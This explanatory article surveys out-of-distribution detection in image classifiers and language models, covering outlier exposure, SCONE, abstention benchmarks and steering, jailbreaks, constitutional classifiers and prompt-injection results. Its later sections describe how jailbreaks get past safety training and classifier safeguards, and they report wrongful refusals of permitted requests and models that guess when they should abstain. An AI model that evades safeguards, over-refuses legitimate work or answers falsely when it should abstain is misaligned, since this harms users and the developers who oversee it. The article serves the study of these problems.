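Outlier exposure teaches a network to be uncertain on images of unknown classes. Li and colleagues tested how this affects the network on images of known classes in an unfamiliar form. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. The outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of photographs from ImageNet categories.

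They then measured accuracy under three covariate shifts. Two used photographs of CIFAR-10 classes from other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. The third, CIFAR-10-C, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and blur, to CIFAR-10's test images. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy across these shifts by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

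Uncertainty makes mistakes easier to cause, even when the network's answer is still right. Suppose a foggy photograph of a cat has logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, and training on outliers shrinks the gap to 0.1. The network still answers "cat", but a change of 0.2 in one logit, perhaps from slightly thicker fog, can now reverse the answer. The penalty on outliers is smallest when all the logits are equal, so it does not train the network to give the right class the highest logit for images that resemble outliers.

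The choice of outliers probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. The outliers come from ImageNet, as do STL-10's images and many of CINIC-10's. The network may have learned to give uncertain predictions for images that look like ImageNet's, even when they show a CIFAR-10 class such as cats. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR-10.

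Li and colleagues point to a deeper tension when a detector is meant to flag any shift. Engineers design networks to make the same predictions when the content of an image stays the same. A convolutional network, for example, responds to a cat in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Using those predictions to detect a covariate shift therefore works against the design. A separate detector would remove that problem, but the conflict over the drawn cat would remain because it comes from the aims themselves.

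If the detector should reject only new classes, the aims are compatible. The harm from outlier exposure is then a fault of the method, which uses the spread of the class probabilities both to choose a label and to detect new classes.

### Attempts to have both

A detector can fail to meet both aims even if it leaves the classifier unchanged. Suppose that, in feature space, drawn dogs lie at a distance of 6 from the training photographs, and photographed foxes, a new class, lie at a distance of 4. No threshold on this distance can accept the drawings and reject the foxes.

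In 2022 Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu proposed the full-spectrum task, in which a detector must accept known classes in a new style and reject new classes. Every method in OpenOOD later had trouble with this task. Their score, SEM, combines two measurements so that style cancels out. One uses features from late in the network, which reflect both content and style, and the other uses simple statistics from early layers, which mostly reflect style. If style accounts for 5 of the drawn dog's 6 units and none of the fox's 4, the dog is left with 1 and the fox with 4, so a threshold of 2 accepts the dog and rejects the fox. However, early layers may not capture every change of style, and some of what they capture may help identify a class.

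SCONE, which Haoyue Bai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from unlabelled "wild" data that a system collects in use. These data mix ordinary images of known classes, altered images of known classes, and images of new classes. Let $g(x)$ be a familiarity score that is positive for inputs the system accepts. SCONE minimises the share of wild inputs that the system accepts, subject to two constraints:

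1. Nearly all labelled familiar images must have a score above a margin $m$, and not just above zero.
2. The classifier must stay accurate on the labelled images.

The margin protects altered images. If familiar photographs only had to score above zero, one with a score of 0.1 would meet the constraint, but a little noise could push it below zero. With a margin of 3, a photograph is still accepted after noise lowers its score by 2. The margin helps only if altering an image changes its score less than changing its class does.

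In one test, Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, noisy CIFAR-10 images as the covariate shift and house numbers as the new classes. An ordinary network classified about 75% of the noisy images correctly, and SCONE about 85%. Outlier exposure that treated all the wild data as outliers reached only about 38%, which is unsurprising because much of that data was noisy images of known classes. But it accepted only about 1% of the house numbers, while SCONE accepted about 11%. WOODS, an earlier method without the margin, lay between them, with about 53% accuracy on the noisy images and 2% of the house numbers accepted. SCONE was therefore much more accurate on the noisy images than outlier exposure or WOODS, but somewhat worse at rejecting new classes.

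The wild data in this test contained the same kind of noise and the same new classes as the data SCONE was later tested on, so the task was closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalization. A developer with wild data from the hospital or road where the model will be used could benefit, but the result is weaker evidence that SCONE would help with a shift that nobody has recorded.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), by Qingyang Zhang and colleagues, reports that several leading detection methods lose accuracy on images with even minor noise. It proposes to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that outlier exposure mixes. The network outputs a positive number $a_k$ for each class, which one can think of as an amount of evidence. The probability of class $k$ and the total evidence are

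$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{a_k}{A}, \qquad A = \sum_{j} a_j.$$

Evidence of 9 for cat and 1 for dog gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and so does evidence of 0.9 and 0.1, but the total evidence $A$ is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. Training can therefore lower $A$ on outliers to mark them as novel, without pushing the probabilities towards an even split. If the evidence for class $k$ is $a_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit, then $\log A$ is the energy score.

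Zhang and colleagues claim the best detection of new classes without a loss of generalization. Their separation removes the fault in outlier exposure, but they measure detection and generalization separately. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 drawings correctly and its detector rejects nearly every aeroplane, a new class. The system would score well on both measures even if the detector also rejected 60 of the drawings, leaving at most 40 correct answers. This would happen if drawings produced low total evidence. A fair test should count how many altered images of known classes the system both accepts and labels correctly, at a threshold that also rejects most new classes.

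### Adversarial training and detection

Fifteen of the ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues compared were trained with the same adversarial procedure but different perturbation budgets, including zero, which amounts to ordinary training. The table gives some of their results, with AUROC averaged over 21 detectors and all the OOD test sets. The budgets are in the maximum norm, and the test images were not adversarially altered.

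| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, zero budget | 76% | 0.89 |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 72% | 0.86 |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 55% | 0.71 |
| AugMix | 78% | 0.90 |
| CutMix | 79% | 0.80 |

Detection got steadily worse as the perturbation budget grew. One possible reason is that the robust networks misclassify more familiar images, and misclassified images are harder to distinguish from new ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC was on average roughly 10 points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for these two groups, weighted by their shares of the familiar images. With a budget of 8/255, the share of misclassified images rises by 21 points, which alone would lower overall AUROC by only about 2 points. The observed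 drop is 18 points, so most of it must have another cause.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of the effect to smaller differences between logits. A network trained to keep its answer under attack tends to change its output slowly as the image changes, so its confidence on familiar images is lower and closer to its confidence on new ones. Consistent with this, they found that across the less accurate networks, most of them adversarially trained, detection with softmax confidence depended strongly on accuracy, while detection with nearest neighbours depended on it only modestly. A developer who needs an adversarially trained classifier may therefore lose less detection performance by using a distance in feature space instead of softmax confidence.

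Training for adversarial robustness does not have to weaken out-of-distribution rejection. A robust network must give the same answer within a small distance of each familiar image, but most new images lie far outside that distance, so the detector's score can still be lower for them. For example, ATOM, which trains on altered outliers, accepted fewer unaltered new images than plain outlier exposure did in its inventors' tests. ATOM's training includes the detector, whereas ordinary adversarial training protects only the labels and does not constrain the detector's score.

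### When better classifiers detect worse

Training without adversarial examples can also harm out-of-distribution detection. CutMix pastes a patch from one photograph onto another and mixes the labels in proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix raised accuracy by about 3 points but lowered detection AUROC by about 9. According to Krumpl and colleagues, strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so these logits overlap more between familiar and new images.

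AugMix also alters training images, by blending several distorted versions of the same photograph, but it keeps the original label. It is designed to make networks more resistant to corruptions, and here it improved accuracy without harming detection. The two methods differ in other ways, so how they handle labels may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the AugMix result shows that training for covariate shift need not weaken detection of new classes.

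Li and colleagues saw a link between accuracy and detection across 54 models, but it became less regular above an accuracy of about 75%. Those models differed in architecture and pretraining data, either of which could improve both accuracy and detection. With both fixed, Krumpl and colleagues found that detection rose with accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (a correlation of 0.38) and declined slightly above it ($-0.08$). The second correlation is so small that accuracy alone is almost no help in predicting detection in that range.

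The match between detector and recipe matters more, though some detectors are less sensitive to it. ReAct, which clips large activations, did nearly its best on the standard network, whose activations have the pattern it relies on. Newer recipes change that pattern. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers, and fDBD, which measures distance to the borders between classes, depend less on the size of activations. Their average performance across all the recipes was only about 2% lower than on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues advise developers who use a customised recipe to choose a detector that is less sensitive to the recipe, or to test several on their own network.

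## Do the distinctions hold for language models?

The developer of a cat-dog classifier can check that none of the training photographs shows an aeroplane and see that neither label fits an aeroplane. These checks are much harder for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data. An outsider cannot tell whether that mix included a given question or one very like it.

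A language model also has no fixed list of classes. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, but it can combine them into any answer, including "I don't know". A semantic shift leaves an image classifier with no right label, whereas a language model nearly always has a right response available, although it may not give it.

Harmful text is not necessarily unfamiliar to a language model. A request for help building a weapon can use ordinary words on a topic that pretraining covered at length, while a request for a limerick in a rare dialect may resemble nothing in the data. A detector of unusual text would accept the weapon request and reject the limerick. "Out of distribution" therefore means little for a language model without a specified reference set, such as the data used to fine-tune it for a task or the uses its developer permits.

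### Fine-tuning data as the reference set

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a conditional language model, which turns one text into another, to summarise BBC news articles. They then tested it on other publishers' news, stories from Reddit and casual dialogues. These are covariate shifts, since a good summary exists for each text. The model failed on some of them, and a common error on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

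The counterpart of softmax confidence for generated text is perplexity. For an input $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and lower values mean more confidence. Perplexity was a poor detector. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail its AUROC was 0.424, worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles.

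Ren and colleagues got better results from the network's features. They averaged the final-layer features over all the tokens of a text, separately for inputs and outputs. Since there are no classes, they fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the BBC inputs and another to the BBC summaries, then measured the Mahalanobis distance to each. The relative version subtracts the distance to a background distribution, which for inputs comes from general web text:

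$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) - \text{MD}(z; \mu_0, \Sigma_0).$$

An article at a distance of 900 from the BBC data and 1,000 from the web text scores $-100$ and counts as familiar. If the distances were swapped, it would score $+100$. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell fine-tuning text from background text and used its logit as a score. The table gives AUROCs for scores computed from the model's outputs.

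| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Linear classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

These results are far better than most for images, but the task may be easier. Articles from one publisher share a house style, so a score can perform well if it tracks where a text came from, much as Lee and Kang found with image datasets.

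For an English-French translation model, every score failed to flag legal texts as unfamiliar, with AUROCs from 0.355 to 0.511. Legal texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did. The failure was harmless because the model translated the legal texts well.

### Selective generation

Users care about the quality of a summary rather than the familiarity of the article, so Ren and colleagues also tried to predict quality. In selective generation, the system shows its output only when the predicted quality is high enough, just as a selective classifier answers only some inputs. The researchers asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 0 for unrelated rankings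 and 1 for identical ones.

| Score | BBC articles only | All datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (outputs) | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity helps find the weaker summaries of BBC articles, where distance is almost useless. Distance helps once the test includes unfamiliar texts. On dialogues alone, perplexity's correlation was only 0.068. The two scores roughly match the division between label uncertainty and novelty in image classifiers, which is why combining them works.

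The combined score adds percentile ranks. A summary in the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 110, so the system withholds it before one in the 60th and 30th percentiles, which scores 90. As Ren and colleagues made the system abstain more often, it dropped Reddit stories and dialogues first and kept the BBC and CNN articles until it was withholding about 30% of its summaries. The combined score is modestly better than perplexity alone. Ignoring ties, its $\tau$ of 0.415 means that it orders about 71% of pairs as people do, against 65% for perplexity.

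Ren and colleagues expected their method to extend to models like GPT-3 but did not test it on one. A summariser has a narrow purpose, and 10,000 BBC articles are a good sample of the text it is meant to handle. But developers fine-tune a chatbot on conversations about almost everything, so an input's distance from that data is probably less informative.

### Reasons to refuse

A chatbot may decline to answer because the input is unfamiliar, because the answer is uncertain, or because someone has prohibited the request. The replies can look alike, but the system has to detect something different in each case.

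| Reason | Example | What the system must recognise | Is it OOD rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A chat transcript sent to a summariser of BBC articles | The input is unlike the reference data | Yes |
| Uncertain answer | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" | More than one film has that title | No |
| Disallowed request | Help with building a weapon | A rule forbids helping | Only if the permitted uses are the reference set |

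Missing knowledge can belong to either of the first two rows. A question about the author of an invented novel is an ordinary sentence containing a name that was not in the model's training data, so novelty causes the uncertainty. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and reports that their behaviour reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones. Other questions are familiar but have no known answer, such as whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy.

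Calling a disallowed request OOD is possible but not very helpful. People wrote the rule that separates allowed from disallowed requests, and they can supply examples of both. The theorems on learning to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone therefore do not apply.

### Do models abstain when they should?

Most recent work on abstention concerns uncertain answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes AbstentionBench as a benchmark of 20 datasets covering unknown answers, unclear intent, missing context, outdated information, false premises and subjective questions. None of these categories depends on distance from the training data.

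Its main measures are recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and on 20 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

Results so far are discouraging. According to *EARS* (2026), AbstentionBench shows that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain, and PhantomBench reports that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse. Small differences between models may be unreliable because the benchmark's automated judge agreed with human annotators only 82.3% of the time. Abstention also doesn't always mean refusal. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points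 out a problem with the question.

*Twin Worlds* (2026) suggests that one cause is that developers train models mainly to maximise benchmark scores, not to recognise their own limits. If a benchmark gives no credit for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", abstaining is penalised as much as an error, so $c = 1$ in Chow's rule. Under that rule, a model should abstain only when its best answer has a probability below zero, which never happens, so a model that always guesses gets the highest expected score.

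More recent models still face this trade-off. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, factual questions on 41 subjects and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. It got more questions right than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong, so it must have declined less often. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, it did better than its predecessor but worse than the other Claude models in the comparison.

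The different reasons for refusing may share some machinery inside a model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, so that a model should answer one and abstain on the other. Separate sets covered ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each set, they took the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two kinds of question, scaled it to unit length, and called the result $\hat{r}$ an abstention direction. They then changed the activations $x$ in one layer while the model was answering:

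$$x' = x + m\,\hat{r}.$$

In the middle layers, a positive $m$ made the model abstain more and a negative $m$ made it abstain less. A direction from one set also affected abstention in the others, so the directions seem to have a common part. That part may represent the act of declining rather than a shared judgement that something is wrong. Adding a direction also raised abstention on answerable questions in all three sets, which suggests that it made the model more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at recognising which questions to decline. The experiments used only small models, with about 3 and 4 billion weights.

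### Why safety training fails on some requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, attributes these failures to two causes. One is competing objectives, where training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model's abilities generalize to some inputs but its safety training does not.

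The mismatch arises because pretraining uses far more data than safety training and covers a much wider range of languages, styles and formats. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns it contains. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) describes the problem inputs as out-of-distribution for safety training but within the broad range of pretraining. The model understands the request and can answer it, but it has not learned to refuse requests in that form. This is a covariate shift in the terms used for images, because the right response is still a refusal, but only one of the model's skills fails.

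Another view is that jailbreaks are adversarial examples. In their survey of language processing, Li and colleagues note that attacks on text usually have to preserve its meaning, and so its correct label. A jailbreak that keeps the harmful purpose meets this condition. However, jailbreaks have no natural perturbation budget. Changing one character is a small edit by one measure but can create a word the model has never seen, while a complete paraphrase can keep the meaning. The attacker, like the spammer in Gilmer and colleagues' objection, also has no original text to stay close to.

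These views lead to different remedies. If the problem is narrow training data, developers should extend safety training to more languages, styles and formats, and testing a random sample of unusual requests should show how many failures remain. If the problem is an attacker who searches for failures, a random sample will miss the rare ones that matter, as it does with images, so developers need to test with adaptive attacks instead. Both problems can apply to the same prompt, since an attacker can search the gaps in training coverage. Neither remedy quite fits failures caused by competing objectives, because a request may be familiar from both stages of training and still set helpfulness against safety.

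### Classifiers that guard the model

Developers can also leave the decision to separate classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted uses thus become the reference set. Language models generated examples of both kinds of content, and the researchers added translations, rewordings and machine-generated attacks. This combines wider coverage with a form of adversarial training. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the response after every token and can stop it midway.

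Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* reports that, in automated tests with attacks held out of training, adding classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which the paper describes as not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 4.4% is a result for the whole system, so it does not show how much the generated attacks contributed. It is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

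Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore relied on people who adapted their attacks to the system. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four systems:

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
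|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| An internal probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier and combines both scores to make the final decision. The system refuses about 0.05% of all exchanges. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they work better together.

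The reduction in computation is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If attempts were independent, 198,000 of them at the first system's rate would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak, one that works across most forbidden questions, for the final system. But nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third system that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's either, and experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

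The size of the drop in wrongful refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction is only about 32% compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The 0.05% may include some requests that deserved refusal.

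### Where the developer draws the line

Such low rates are possible partly because few users ask about topics close to the forbidden ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that legitimate research can closely resemble harmful work, such as when a vaccine maker has to grow the pathogen. The company therefore kept a safety margin in which the classifier would block requests that were very likely benign.

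In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks after it rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. It said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no attack success rate, so the announcement does not show whether the change made the classifier less robust.

A developer can also reduce false positives by allowing more kinds of requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the newer model is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. This change moves such requests inside the reference set, so this part of the improvement does not require a better classifier.

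### What the model does without extra safeguards

Training the model itself involves the same two errors. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, improved on Haiku 4.5 in both respects. It refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6%, and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Each group contained only 61 different requests, which Anthropic ran ten times each. Haiku 5.5's wrongful refusal rate of 1.1% is much higher than the classifiers' 0.05%, at least partly because every permitted request in this test was borderline.

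The closest counterpart to adversarial robustness in the original sense is resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for its user. The user's request is legitimate and has a right answer, so the model should ignore the planted instructions and finish the task. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5's rate was still 24.4% on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall rate of 1.0%.

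Another test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. The attacker had not trained against Haiku 5.5, so the attack was not fully adaptive.
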